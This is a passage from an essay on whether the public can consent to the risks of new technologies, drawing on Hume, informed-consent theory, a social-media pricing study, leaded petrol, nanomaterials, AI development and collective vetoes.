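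If Starr was right that society has already struck a balance between risk and benefit, the more dangerous items should also have been the more beneficial ones. Fischhoff's participants saw little systematic relation between the two, and they thought most of the current risks were too high. The levels of risk they called acceptable, however, did rise with benefit. Both Starr's analysis of behavior and Fischhoff's survey therefore support the idea that people think a larger benefit justifies a larger danger. They differ on whether people would accept the dangers they currently live with.

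The 2013 average ratings also show almost no relation between benefit and risk. Vaccinations scored 70 for benefit and 20 for risk, nuclear power 58 and 64, smoking 13 and 56, and food colouring 17 for both. Across all 30 items in Fox-Glassman and Weber's table, the correlation is about 0.06.

In the 1978 study, the nine scales for rating risks reduced to two broad qualities. Dread covered risks that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level, and the unknown covered risks that are new, delayed, poorly understood and involuntary. Together they predicted how much danger people would accept for a given benefit. Choice mattered, as Starr had said, but was one consideration among several. In the later study, lack of choice and lack of control had become more closely tied to dread, and dread counted for more.

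Both samples were small, and neither represented the country. The 2013 sample was 83 people recruited online, eight of whom Fox-Glassman and Weber excluded for not reading the instructions. A standard objection to surveys like these is that people can call a risk too high without giving anything up. Someone who wants cars to be five times safer may refuse to pay extra for a safer one. But much of the danger of driving comes from road design and other drivers, which a car buyer can't change. Her purchase shows that she prefers having this car on these roads to having no car, but it doesn't show whether she accepts the risks of the roads.

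### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

John Locke faced the same problem in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He held that a government may rule only people who have consented to it, but few people ever say that they consent. He therefore argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its highways consents tacitly, and must obey its laws for as long as he stays. He could treat this as consent because he thought that anyone who had consented only tacitly was free to sell his land and leave.

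David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. He said one might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on the ship, although someone carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he jumped off. Hume also argued that staying can imply consent only if a person thinks the matter depends on his choice, and that most subjects think they owe obedience by birth. He did allow that a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its government and laws comes close to giving real tacit consent.

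The passenger probably should obey the captain, as a defender of Locke could argue, because a ship full of people who ignore orders is a danger to everyone on it. If so, his duty comes from everyone's safety, and his decision to stay aboard adds nothing to it.

Hume's two objections suggest a test for technologies. Using a technology shows consent to it only if people can avoid it without serious hardship and everyone concerned understands avoiding it as refusal.

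Refusal can be a realistic option even if it involves some loss, since anyone who turns down a useful product loses its benefits. A better measure is how much worse off refusing leaves a person than if the technology had never arrived. Someone who decides against skiing is about as well off as if nobody had invented skis, whereas the man on the ship would be far worse off if he left than if nobody had carried him aboard. The person must also know that using the technology will count as consent, and its suppliers must be prepared to treat not using it as refusal. Hume's foreigner meets both conditions. A family that stays in its house after a power company builds a line next door meets neither, because moving is expensive and the company never treated the family's staying as an answer to any question.

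If a technology fails the test, the number of people who use it is poor evidence of consent. This does not make the technology wrong, but the case for it has to rest on something other than how many people use it.

### What students would pay to be rid of an app

Using social media seems to be a clear case of accepting a technology's risks, because the apps are free and anyone can delete them. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) examined what the apps' popularity means by asking American college students to put prices on TikTok and Instagram.

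The researchers first asked students the usual question of how much they would have to be paid to switch off their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They would later draw a sum at random and offer it to a student only if she had said she would take it, so she had no reason to exaggerate. Next they asked what she would want if the other participating students at her university were also being asked to switch off. Last, they asked what she would pay, or want to be paid, for all the participating students, including her, to switch off together. They told students that this would really happen if two-thirds of the university signed up.

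The most recent figures are in a policy brief by the same economists, *Product market traps in social media* (2026).

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment a user wants to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment a user wants if other students are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average sum a user would pay for all to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same, counting non-users as well | $43 | $9 |
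| Users who would rather all quit | 60% | 46% |
| Users who say they prefer a world without the app | 33% | 57% |

A student can want payment to quit an app and still prefer that nobody had it. Let her well-being, in dollars, be zero when nobody around her has the app, *u* when everyone has it, including her, and *n* when everyone has it except her. She would want to be paid *u* − *n* to quit alone, and the app's existence is worth *u* to her. Bursztyn and colleagues call the situation a product market trap when *u* − *n* is positive and *u* is negative. For the average TikTok user, *u* is −24 and *u* − *n* is 55, so *n* is −79. She loses $24 by living with the app and would lose $79 by being the only one without it, so she keeps it. For Instagram, *n* is −53.

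By the test drawn from Hume, refusing TikTok is too harmful for the $55 to show that the app makes its users better off, because a student who quits alone ends up much worse off than if the app had never existed. Economists who relied on revealed preference would consider only the $55 and conclude that users benefit. Among users who kept an app they wished everyone would switch off, the most common main reason was fear of missing out, given by 76 per cent of such Instagram users and 40 per cent of such TikTok users.

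The experiment has several limits. All the participants were students. In their 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues report a main sample of 291 TikTok users and 304 non-users, but only 230 users and 25 non-users for Instagram. Many students dropped out at the start, since only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users agreed to give their account names. Some refused for privacy reasons and others because they did not want to be offline while their friends were online, so the people most attached to the apps may be missing. The two ways of asking also gave different results. Sixty per cent of TikTok users put a negative price on the app, but only a third said outright that they would prefer a world without it.

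Another difficulty is that a student might pay to switch off everyone's TikTok because she thinks it is bad for other people. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which students valued however the question was asked, so the result is unlikely to reflect the wording or a general dislike of technology companies. It could still reflect a low opinion of TikTok in particular, and the $39 in the table's second row is a reason to take that possibility seriously. If missing out were the only harm, a student whose friends had left would have little to fear, and any value she still placed on the app would come from enjoying it. That enjoyment should also count in the app's favour when everyone is on it, yet she would pay to end it for everyone. Either she expected few of the others to accept the offer to quit, or their use of the app bothers her even while she is using it herself.

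A sizeable minority of TikTok users were glad the app existed, and for them using it may well amount to accepting its risks. The policy brief argues that a platform's earliest users are mostly people like this, because at that stage nobody yet misses out by staying away. People who join later are more likely to be avoiding exclusion. For new technologies in general, this means that the first users choose most freely but do so when least is known about the effects, and by the time others know more, refusing has become harder for them.

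One may object that all of social life works this way. People learn a language because others speak it, and nobody says they were forced to learn it. The student does permit the company to show her videos and perhaps to collect her data, but her having an account does not show that she agreed to live on a campus where everyone has one.

### Nanomaterials in the shop and at work

Individual consent has a better chance of working with engineered nanomaterials, substances that chemists build at a scale of billionths of a metre to make them more reactive or mobile. Manufacturers have put them in sports equipment, building materials and shoe polish. When Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016) wrote *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, toxicologists disagreed about whether they were hazardous, and the limits of measuring instruments made it difficult to set safe exposure levels for workers.

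Spruit and her co-authors do not think this uncertainty rules out consent. People who volunteer for drug trials face more of it, and their consent is valid if the researchers are open about what they do not know. The greater obstacle is that many exposures are collective, as when particles escape into air or water. Hansson had identified two situations in which one person might still decide for herself, buying a product and taking a job, and Spruit and her colleagues examine both. They consider how much the person at risk depends on the one who creates the risk, how close the two are, and whether they want the same thing.

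If a shopper can choose between two tins of shoe polish at about the same price, and one is labelled as containing a nanomaterial whose health effects are still unknown, buying that tin is fairly good evidence that she accepts the risk to her own skin and lungs, since the other would cost her a little shine at most. Without the label, her purchase is not evidence of this, because she knows nothing of the material. The maker is a distant company that profits from the sale, so unlike a doctor it has little occasion to find out whether she has understood the risk. Spruit and colleagues also write that "Reflection cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives," and if every maker switches to the new material, the label no longer helps her.

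A worker in the factory that makes the polish is in nearly the opposite position. His employer is close at hand and can explain the material, answer questions and report new findings. But he depends on the employer for his living, so he may lose his job if he refuses. Evidence from mining suggests that extra pay for danger may not settle the matter for him as it did for the logger. The wage-setting manuals that Otway and Cohen consulted attributed at most a tenth of industrial pay to hazard. For his consent to mean much, the employer would have to offer him other work at similar pay if he refused, and he would have to know about the offer before he answered.

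Even at its best, this kind of consent covers only a known person's exposure to a named material. It does not cover the neighbours downstream, or whether anyone should be developing nanomaterials for shoe polish at all. Asveld thinks people will want a say in that last kind of question, but companies and engineers answer it before there is a product to accept or refuse.

### Consenting to a product and to the project behind it

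Companies that build advanced AI present the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had 100 million active users two months after its release, and some people take this as proof that the public consents to what the companies are doing. Vox reporter Sigal Samuel responded to them in a 2024 essay on whether AI companies need the public's permission.

Samuel replies that much of the public does not know the drawbacks of these systems, such as the energy they consume, and that many people use technology they would rather avoid because they fear falling behind at work. She says that she would not be on the social network X if her job as a journalist did not seem to require it. These are good replies, but they do not apply to everybody. A well-informed person who uses a chatbot to write her shopping list, and could easily do without it, has accepted the chatbot.

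Samuel's remaining reply, which applies even to her, is that using the present product does not amount to agreeing to the companies' attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Samuel uses the term for a general-purpose reasoning machine that outstrips humans, and contrasts it with narrow AI, meaning systems built for one specific task. That distinction is not very clear, since the same chatbot can edit prose, write code and plan a week's meals. It is clearer to distinguish the present product from the further systems that its sales help to pay for.

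Subscribers to a chatbot can accept the risks it poses to them, but no number of subscribers can accept the risks of a far more powerful system on behalf of people who have never used a chatbot. The companies' defenders could answer that users know where their money goes. Many do, and a person who knowingly pays for a project may share responsibility for its results, but sharing responsibility doesn't give her the right to permit the project on other people's behalf.

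Cancelling her subscription would not count as refusing the project, either. The company would stop charging her and go on building, and it would have no reason to take the cancellation as opposition to AGI, since she may have found a better chatbot. Starr made a similar leap when he used the deaths people tolerated from ordinary electricity to measure what they would tolerate from nuclear power. They had paid for electric light, but nobody had asked them about reactors. An AI company could at least ask its users directly, but it would have to tell them what they were agreeing to, and it does not know what the finished system would do.

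## Whether people can consent to effects that nobody can foresee

Not knowing what a technology will do does not automatically prevent people from consenting to it, just as unknown side effects do not automatically prevent them from consenting to a drug trial. Whether they can consent depends largely on why the facts are missing.

In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) imagine a drug with four risks, A, B, C and D. One researcher knows only about A and B. She tells a volunteer about both and adds that there may be risks nobody knows about. Another researcher also knows about C but tells her volunteer the same thing. The two volunteers understand the same facts about the drug, yet it seems clear that only the volunteer whose researcher disclosed every risk she knew about has given valid consent.

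Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, compares two patients who are given radium enemas. In 1900, a researcher tells his patient every danger he knows of, but nobody has yet discovered the dangers of radioactivity. In 2000, another researcher knows about these dangers but doesn't mention them. Only the patient in 2000 has grounds to complain that the researcher should have told him about them.

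People can also be ignorant of things they could easily have found out. Suppose the researcher does not know about risk C because she has not read the published studies. Millum and Bromwich (2021), in *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, criticise her but do not accuse her of fraud, because she cannot steer the volunteer's decision by withholding a fact she does not have. Dougherty's stricter account requires her to disclose whatever one could reasonably expect her to know, and if the volunteer agreed because she failed to do so, his consent is invalid. For new technologies the stricter account seems better, since otherwise a company could keep its customers' consent valid by not testing its products.

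### Leaded petrol and the claim that nobody knew

A danger that a company hid or never looked for can easily be mistaken for one that nobody could have foreseen. In the early 1920s General Motors and its subsidiaries began promoting tetraethyl lead as a petrol additive that stops engines from knocking. They sold it as Ethyl, a name that did not mention lead. According to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, the additive damaged the intelligence and behaviour of millions of children and caused early deaths from heart and kidney disease among adults. The review calls this a classic example of a society adopting an unproven technology without regard for the consequences.

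Some people took the danger of leaded petrol seriously. On 21 April 1925 Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned safety engineers that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens to the situation". The New York Times covered the speech, and *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* reprints part of it. A month later Henderson testified at a federal hearing on the lead additive.

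The makers had more reason than most to take him seriously. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz, in *A "Gift of God"?* (1985), describe how five workers died of poisoning in October 1924 at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey that made the compound. General Motors was paying the US Bureau of Mines to test the additive's safety, and the company that sold Ethyl had secured the right to approve the Bureau's findings before publication. After the hearing, a committee of experts examined drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported no good grounds for a ban, but warned that years of widespread use might bring different results and asked for further study. For decades, scientists paid by the industry did most of that research.

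The drivers who bought Ethyl were therefore ignorant for several reasons. The makers knew that it contained a poison and chose a name that did not mention it. Experts had asked what small doses would do over many years, and independent researchers could have begun to find out. Perhaps nobody in 1925 could have foreseen how little lead it takes to affect a child's mind. Defenders of the additive could truthfully say that nobody had proved exhaust fumes harmful to the public, partly because few people outside the industry had investigated.

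The shortage of research was still an obstacle in 1972, nearly fifty years after Henderson's speech, when the US Environmental Protection Agency first proposed to regulate lead in petrol on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* reports that the official who wrote the proposal struggled to find scientists who would support it publicly, and that few published studies backed it. The agency proposed the rule anyway because it read the law as allowing prudent action without irrefutable evidence. A company that says nobody could have known about a danger should at least have to show what it did to find out.

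### How much a person has to understand

Some effects of a technology remain unknown even after an honest search for them. Whether people can still consent depends on how much they must understand, and philosophers disagree widely about that.

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp hold in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) that consent requires autonomously authorising an act, which a person can do only if she understands the act's nature, purpose, risks and benefits, and the alternatives to it. This understanding can come from any source, so a patient who is a doctor may need no explanation. Beauchamp has since written that a person's understanding need not be complete, but that missing even one risk can sometimes invalidate her consent.

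By this standard, a good deal of medical research goes ahead without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich cite a survey of American cancer patients in clinical trials, in which 29 per cent wrongly agreed that their treatment was proven to be the best for their cancer, and another 40 per cent were unsure. Sixty-four per cent did not recognise that the trial carried risks beyond those of standard care. In another study, a panel of experts agreed on what people must understand before they join research that uses stored tissue samples. The panel then learned that a third of potential participants did not understand all of it. For several of the facts, over 30 per cent of the panel were unwilling to turn away people who did not understand them.

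Millum and Bromwich think that reluctance may be justified. In their view, the person consenting needs to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is permitting. The person asking for consent must tell her anything he knows that he has reason to think bears on her decision and that she would reasonably expect to hear. If he doesn't, he controls her choice by controlling what she knows. He must also present the facts in a way she can understand, but her consent can be valid even if she never understands them.

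Two cases in Bromwich and Millum's earlier paper show the difference. In 1963 researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients to find out how quickly a weakened body would reject the cells. The doctor who obtained most of the consents told patients the injection was a skin test for immunity. He did not mention cancer, for fear of alarming them. In the other case, an imaginary asthma patient called Dawn joins a study, stops reading the consent form after two minutes and signs it. Dawn and the Brooklyn patients lacked facts they ought to have had, but Bromwich and Millum think that only the Brooklyn patients were victims of fraud and that Dawn's consent may be valid.

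On this account, people can easily consent to effects that nobody can foresee, because nobody can withhold unknown facts from them and they don't need to understand the risks. This account works well for an injection, which a doctor can describe without mentioning its side effects. A technology that changes how people live is harder to describe without its effects. A resident of Minamata who understood only that a factory would make acetaldehyde nearby would have understood very little of what she was permitting.

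Dougherty thinks that valid consent has several separate conditions, each with its own justification. He starts from an example by Thomas Scanlon in which officials dig up hazardous waste to move it, and a pedestrian takes a short cut through the site and is injured. Who is responsible depends on whether the officials had a good reason to dig, took reasonable precautions and warned people, as well as on what the pedestrian was thinking. If he took the short cut because they had put up no warning, they cannot defend themselves by saying that he chose to take it. Similarly, a surgeon cannot rely on a patient's signature if the patient signed because the surgeon did not mention that the operation would leave him sterile.

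A person can also be too poorly informed to consent even when nobody is at fault. Dougherty imagines a medic who finds a refugee trapped in a partly collapsed shelter. Pulling her out carries a 50 per cent risk of paralysis. Engineers could free her safely, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the shelter will collapse and kill her before they arrive. The medic could also prop up the structure with a beam, but this would crush her foot. They share no language, so the medic can only gesture that he wants to move her, and she gives a thumbs-up. He has done everything he could to inform her, but Dougherty holds that she has not validly consented, because she doesn't know the danger or the alternatives. The medic has to do what is best for her instead.

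Dougherty allows people to take on some risks that they don't understand. A patient who can't follow an explanation of a drug's side effects may still grasp that they are likely and minor, and this may be enough for her to accept responsibility for not knowing more. But she needs to know roughly how likely and how bad the effects are, and nobody can tell her that about effects nobody has thought of.

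It also seems possible to consent to a surprise. If a friend asks, "May I surprise you?" and you say yes, you seem to have consented to something without knowing what it is. But if the surprise is a punch, you can fairly complain that you never agreed to that. One explanation is that you had a rough range of surprises in mind and consented only to those. Dougherty gives a harder case, in which the friend strokes a tendon in your forearm and your fingers curl up, which you had no idea was possible. He thinks the question is close but is inclined to say that you did not strictly consent to this, although the friend may have been free to do it because you wanted a new experience. If he is right, people who welcome a new technology "whatever it brings" have consented at most to the kinds of change they could have had in mind.

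### The argument that ignorance makes consent impossible

In 1989, Dodds and Jones went further and doubted that a surrogate mother could give fully informed consent. A woman who agrees to carry a child for another couple cannot be certain how attached to it she will become, even if she expects to feel nothing. She finds out only by going through the pregnancy, after she has promised to give the child up. No further explanation from her doctor would help. Terese McFadden, a former surrogate, wrote in 1988 that near the end of her pregnancy she realised she wanted to keep the baby.

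L. A. Paul developed a more general version of this argument in *Transformative Experience* (2014), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* discusses. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person what something is like in a way nothing else could and also changes what she cares about most. Her main example is becoming a parent. People often make such choices by imagining each possible future and asking how good it would be for them. Paul argues that a prospective parent cannot do this, because she cannot imagine the experience well enough to judge how good it would be and may want different things once she has had it.

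The argument is easier to compare with other kinds of ignorance by looking at the standard formula for the expected value of a choice, which multiplies the value *u* of each possible outcome by its probability *p* and adds the results:

EV = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Someone choosing under uncertainty doesn't know the probabilities of the outcomes, and Paul's prospective parent doesn't know how good or bad some of them would be. Under ignorance, some of the outcomes themselves are unknown, and nobody knows how many. Suppose a treatment has a 90 per cent chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a harm worth −20. Its expected value is 9 − 2 = 7, so it seems worthwhile. If there is also a 5 per cent chance of a further harm worth −300 that nobody has thought of, the true expected value is 7 − 15 = −8, but the patient can't tell this from her calculation.

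Some writers have concluded that certain medical treatments are beyond informed consent. One is psychedelic therapy, which can change a patient's values and is hard to describe to anyone who has not tried it. Egerton (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, sees a dilemma for doctors. If a doctor treats the decision to have such a treatment as an ordinary one, she gives the patient information that he may be unable to act on. If she treats it as transformative, she cannot tell whether she is helping him decide well.

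### Replies on behalf of the patient

One reply is that people can often imagine enough of a new experience to make a decision. People with body integrity identity disorder feel that a healthy limb does not belong to them, and many practise living without it, for example by tying up a leg and using crutches. A study of 21 people with the disorder who later had an amputation found that they were very happy with their bodies and that none regretted the operation. It had done what they wanted, which is some evidence that they had understood it.

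Low rates of regret are weaker evidence that people understood what they agreed to. Most surrogate mothers do not regret their decision, but some may be content only because the experience changed them. Regret does not prove that a person misunderstood, either. About 20 per cent of women who choose sterilisation at 30 or younger later regret it, and some of them may have known the odds and been unlucky.

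People can also rely on what others report. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mystery box: everyone who looks inside enjoys it but cannot say what it was like. It seems rational to look, even though you cannot imagine what you will see. Paul answers that you would then be choosing without regard to what the experience would be like for you, and that decisions such as whether to have a child should not be made on other people's valuations. Whether or not Paul is right, the first society to adopt a technology cannot rely on reports the way a prospective parent can, because no other society has used it yet.

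A more theoretical reply starts from the purpose of informed consent, which arose to let patients make decisions that doctors used to make for them. Doctors explain treatments so that their greater knowledge doesn't give them power over patients. When a doctor doesn't know the effects either, she has no such advantage. She cannot have a duty to reveal what nobody knows, but she can tell the patient that there may be effects nobody can predict, and the patient can understand that. If ignorance made consent impossible, doctors would presumably have to refuse to provide such treatments, and a rule meant to protect patients' choices would prevent them from making this one. Even Julian Savulescu, whose standard for an autonomous medical choice is among the most demanding, accepts that a patient may choose to explore the unknown once she has gathered the facts she can.

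This reply is persuasive when the patient recognises her ignorance. Suppose two patients take the same new drug, which will damage the kidneys in a way nobody has discovered. One believes the drug is harmless to the kidneys. The other has heard that nobody has tested this and has no opinion. The second patient can take her ignorance into account, perhaps by deciding that her illness is bad enough to justify the risk, but the first cannot allow for an error she does not know she is making. On this view, a mistaken belief can invalidate consent that rests on it, whereas acknowledged ignorance does not. Much of the public that used leaded petrol was in the first patient's position.

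Telling people that there may be unknown risks does not guarantee that they acknowledge their ignorance. *Premature consent and patient duties* discusses the distinction between patients who understand what a doctor told them and patients who also believe it. A shopper can read that a material has "unknown long-term effects", understand the label, and still wrongly believe that no shop would be allowed to sell the material if it were dangerous. Taylor argues in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance* that false beliefs can undermine a person's consent without making her decision any less autonomous, so the shopper's choice may still be her own.

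The case of someone who has never thought of the question is less clear. She can't suspend judgement about whether a chemical crosses the placenta if the possibility has never occurred to her. At best she can ask in general whether there might be serious effects nobody has thought of, leave that question open, and decide how bold she wants to be. That seems enough for consent when an explorer or a volunteer in a first drug trial knows that the list of dangers is incomplete and goes ahead anyway.

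### When the gamble is not only one's own

The explorer and the volunteer mostly put themselves at risk. But if a hundred people in a town of a thousand knowingly accept an untested chemical in the water supply, the other nine hundred have not consented. The replies defending the patient's consent are therefore much weaker in such cases, and risks that fall on many people at once raise further problems.

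Stopping a patient, for her own good, from taking a drug is paternalistic because it overrules her about her own life. That worry about taking choices away from patients doesn't apply to stopping her from putting the same drug in a reservoir, since the purpose is to protect other people.

The argument that nobody has a duty to reveal the unknown clears an honest developer of blame for saying nothing, but it does not show that people have consented. Dougherty's medic was blameless too, and he still did not have the refugee's consent. He could act without it because every option was dangerous, including doing nothing, and because he was acting for her benefit. The maker of a vaccine could make the same argument during an epidemic, but the maker of a new shoe polish could not.

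Dougherty's reasoning may make it harder for developers who admit their ignorance to rely on consent. He holds that you cannot rely on someone's permission if you know that she gave it only because she was too poorly placed to decide. The researcher in 1900 did not know this about his patient, but a company that announces it cannot predict what its system will do knows that the public is poorly placed to judge the system. The announcement is still worth making because people may know enough to refuse a technology even when they know too little to permit it.

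Acknowledging ignorance is also harder for a population than for a patient. A doctor can ask one patient what she has understood and correct her. Among millions of people, some will be sure that a technology is safe, others will be sure that it will end in disaster, and many will never have thought about it. Only those who realise that the effects are unknown meet the condition that made the patient's consent valid.

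One objection is that this standard would forbid almost everything. Having a child or publishing a book may affect strangers in ways nobody can foresee, and nobody thinks these acts require the strangers' consent. The objection is right that people may do many things to one another without consent, but that does not mean the strangers have consented. Such acts are usually permissible because the likely effects are small, because everyone benefits from the same freedom, or because others can respond if things go wrong. A developer can appeal to similar reasons, and sometimes they will be good enough, but they are weaker for a technology with very large effects that nobody can reverse.

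A patient in a trial can usually withdraw if new dangers appear, which makes it more reasonable for her to enroll. A society often cannot abandon a technology as easily, because by the time it learns the effects, it may depend on the technology too heavily. Writers on technology call this problem the control dilemma.

### Approval after the fact

Approving of a technology later is not the same as consenting to it, because permission has to be in place when someone acts on it. If a surgeon operates without asking, the patient may be delighted with the result and decide not to complain, but the surgeon still operated without her permission. Likewise, most people are glad to have electric light, but their approval now does not mean that people consented to it when it was introduced.

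Another problem is that technologies shape the people who later judge them. Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that he will then lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Suppose he inherits, becomes a contented landowner and thinks his younger self was foolish. The young man had, if anything, refused this change, and his later contentment does not mean that he consented to it.

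Hearing parents of a deaf child may face a version of this problem. If they want her to have a cochlear implant, which gives some access to sound, they usually have to decide before she is three. She may grow up among hearing people and be glad to have the implant, or grow up in a deaf community without it and be just as glad not to have it. Because she might approve of either decision, her approval cannot show that her parents made the better one. Similarly, a country that built its towns around cars may be happy with cars, but it might have been equally happy with railways.

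Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend policies that steer people towards choices that leave them better off "as judged by themselves". This test works for pension schemes that enrol workers automatically, because people want money for old age at both 30 and 70. It fails when a policy changes what people want, because the policy may have produced their later judgement. Richard Pettigrew has proposed taking a weighted average of a person's earlier and later preferences. Suppose people rate a change at −6 beforehand and +8 after living with it. With equal weights the average is +1, but if the earlier rating counts twice as much, it is about −1.3.

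Paul objects that this treats a person's future self as somebody else. The objection is weaker for changes that take generations, because the people who approve later often are somebody else. But the weights then balance the interests of different people, and nobody has consented to that balance, even if it is sensible.

People shaped by a technology may also decide what happens to it next. Jennifer Morton has observed something similar at elite universities, where students may arrive with no wish to defend the privileges of an elite, become members of it by the time they graduate, and then influence the policies that decide who has the same opportunities. A generation that grew up with a technology may likewise design schools, streets and laws around it, making it even harder for the next generation to imagine living without it.

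Later approval is still some evidence, and it is stronger evidence when the technology did what people had wanted beforehand, as the amputations did. If parents who had seen children die of diphtheria welcomed a vaccine because fewer children died, they would have recognised that reason before the vaccine existed. The views of people who have lived both with and without a technology are more useful than the views of people who have known only one, although people who have known both may be attached to what they grew up with. Disapproval is often stronger evidence than approval, because people tend to get used to what surrounds them. The Instagram users who told Bursztyn and colleagues that they would prefer a world without the app had already lived with it. People who approve of a technology today can consent to its continued use, at least for themselves, if they can still give it up.

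Philosophers of technology call such shifts in values *techno-moral change*. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra's *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* (2023) describes several ways they happen. A technology can give people new options, change what they expect of one another, or change how they see a situation. The mechanical ventilator did all three. Once hospitals could keep a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had irreversibly stopped, doctors and families had to decide when to switch off the machine, and surgeons saw these patients as a possible source of organs for transplants. In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed that such patients be considered dead, and many countries later adopted some version of the idea.

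Hardly anyone could have accepted or rejected this consequence when ventilators first came into use, because the idea of a dead person with a beating heart did not yet exist. Later approval of the change therefore involves more than people getting used to it. Some of it may reflect learning, since doctors had met a kind of patient that the old definition of death did not cover. Convenience may also have played a part, because the new definition freed hospital beds and made more organs available. Telling learning from convenience requires asking whether the reasons people give would persuade someone who knew the facts but had nothing to gain from the technology. A poll showing that most people now accept brain death is not enough to determine this.

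## Risks that fall on many people at once and on people not yet born

A patient who takes an untested drug accepts a risk only to herself, but a chemical plant or a reactor endangers everyone within reach of it. One resident cannot accept that danger while her neighbours refuse it, because the plant either runs or it doesn't. If consent is to decide whether it runs, everyone it endangers has to consent.

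### When everyone has a veto

Suppose a company will build a plant near a town of 10,000 people only if every one of them agrees. Support is unusually high, and each resident agrees with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others. On average, ten people would refuse, and the probability that everyone agrees is about 1 in 22,000 (0.999 to the power of 10,000). If residents of smaller places were equally likely to agree, a hamlet of 100 would be unanimous about nine times in ten, and a village of 1,000 a little more than one time in three. For the town to have an even chance of unanimity, each resident's chance of refusing would have to be below about 1 in 14,000.

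Neighbours persuade one another, so a town may come closer to agreement than it would in a calculation that treats each decision as independent. But one firm opponent is still enough to stop the plant, and people have a reason to hold out, because if the company needs every signature, the last person to sign can demand almost any price.

Hansson concludes that informed consent does not fit groups. In medicine it is a right to veto, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it gives this power to a single person who is not an expert. That is reasonable when the operation is on her own body, but if everyone near an engineering project had the same right, one person could deprive all the others of a railway or a waterworks. Identifying exactly who is affected is also hard, since smoke, for example, crosses parish boundaries. Hansson's most important objection is that a request for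 consent presents people with a finished plan to accept or reject, when they may have wanted a say in what the alternatives were.

A defender of the veto could answer that this shows only that unanimity is inconvenient. If ten people refuse a danger, the other 9,990 do not gain their permission by outnumbering them. That is correct, and building the plant would need some justification other than the consent of those ten. But if the plant would have replaced coal stoves, a veto leaves people breathing coal smoke, which they did not consent to either. A veto always protects the existing arrangement, however dangerous it is. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia entry, warns that a rule of actual consent would produce a "society of stalemates".

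### Consent through representatives

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger tried to keep the requirement of consent without giving each person a veto. Their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, describes engineering as an experiment on society that therefore needs its subjects' consent. When engineers cannot identify the subjects individually, Martin and Schinzinger substitute two conditions. The information a rational person would need to decide must be widely available in a form people can understand. A group representing many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk must also consent on the subjects' behalf.

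Most of the Minamata petitioners of 1959 did not live on fish from the bay, so the requirement of similar exposure would have ruled them out as proxies for the fishing families.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, objects that the proposal does not say whether the proxies must be unanimous. If they must, any one of them can still veto the technology, though fewer people hold that power. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent, although it may be a good way to respect people's autonomy. He also points out that when a technology is new, the information a rational person would need may not exist.

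The arithmetic supports his first objection. If 20 representatives each agree with a probability of 0.999, they will be unanimous 98 per cent of the time. But the ten people who would have refused still live in the town, and the committee agrees mainly because none of them is likely to be on it. The proxies' agreement is better described as authorisation, and a separate argument is needed to show that they were entitled to decide. Van de Poel gives up consent as the test and proposes a longer list of conditions drawn from the ethics of medical research.

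### If every risk violated a right

One might try to protect the ten objectors by giving everyone a right against being put at risk. An example in Steigleder (2012), *Risk and Rights*, shows why this is attractive. Smith and Jones enter a room and find a pistol, and neither knows whether it is loaded. Smith aims it at Jones and pulls the trigger. The pistol is empty, so Jones is unhurt and may not even notice, but Smith has still wronged him.

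If every imposed risk violates a right, however, almost no action is permissible. Driving to work carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian, and lighting a stove carries a small chance of burning down the house next door. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Most people think it is wrong to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running somebody over, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in a billion. In 1974 Robert Nozick asked how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates a right.

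No one has found a convincing way to derive such a limit. *Risk Ethics* adds that a fixed limit would ignore benefits, even though a danger that is tolerable in a vaccine may be unacceptable in a firework. Small risks also add up. A person who faces a one-in-a-million chance of death from each of 10,000 sources has a total chance of about 1 per cent, even if every source is below the limit.

The collectivist principle, as *Risk Ethics* calls it, avoids paralysis by allowing any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms. But it would also allow Hansson's imaginary factory, whose neighbours bear all of the harm for a small share of the gain. The individualist principle allows a risk only if the person exposed gains more than she loses, which lets a few people block changes that would help nearly everyone. An acceptable replacement for consent has to fall between the two.

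### What people could agree to

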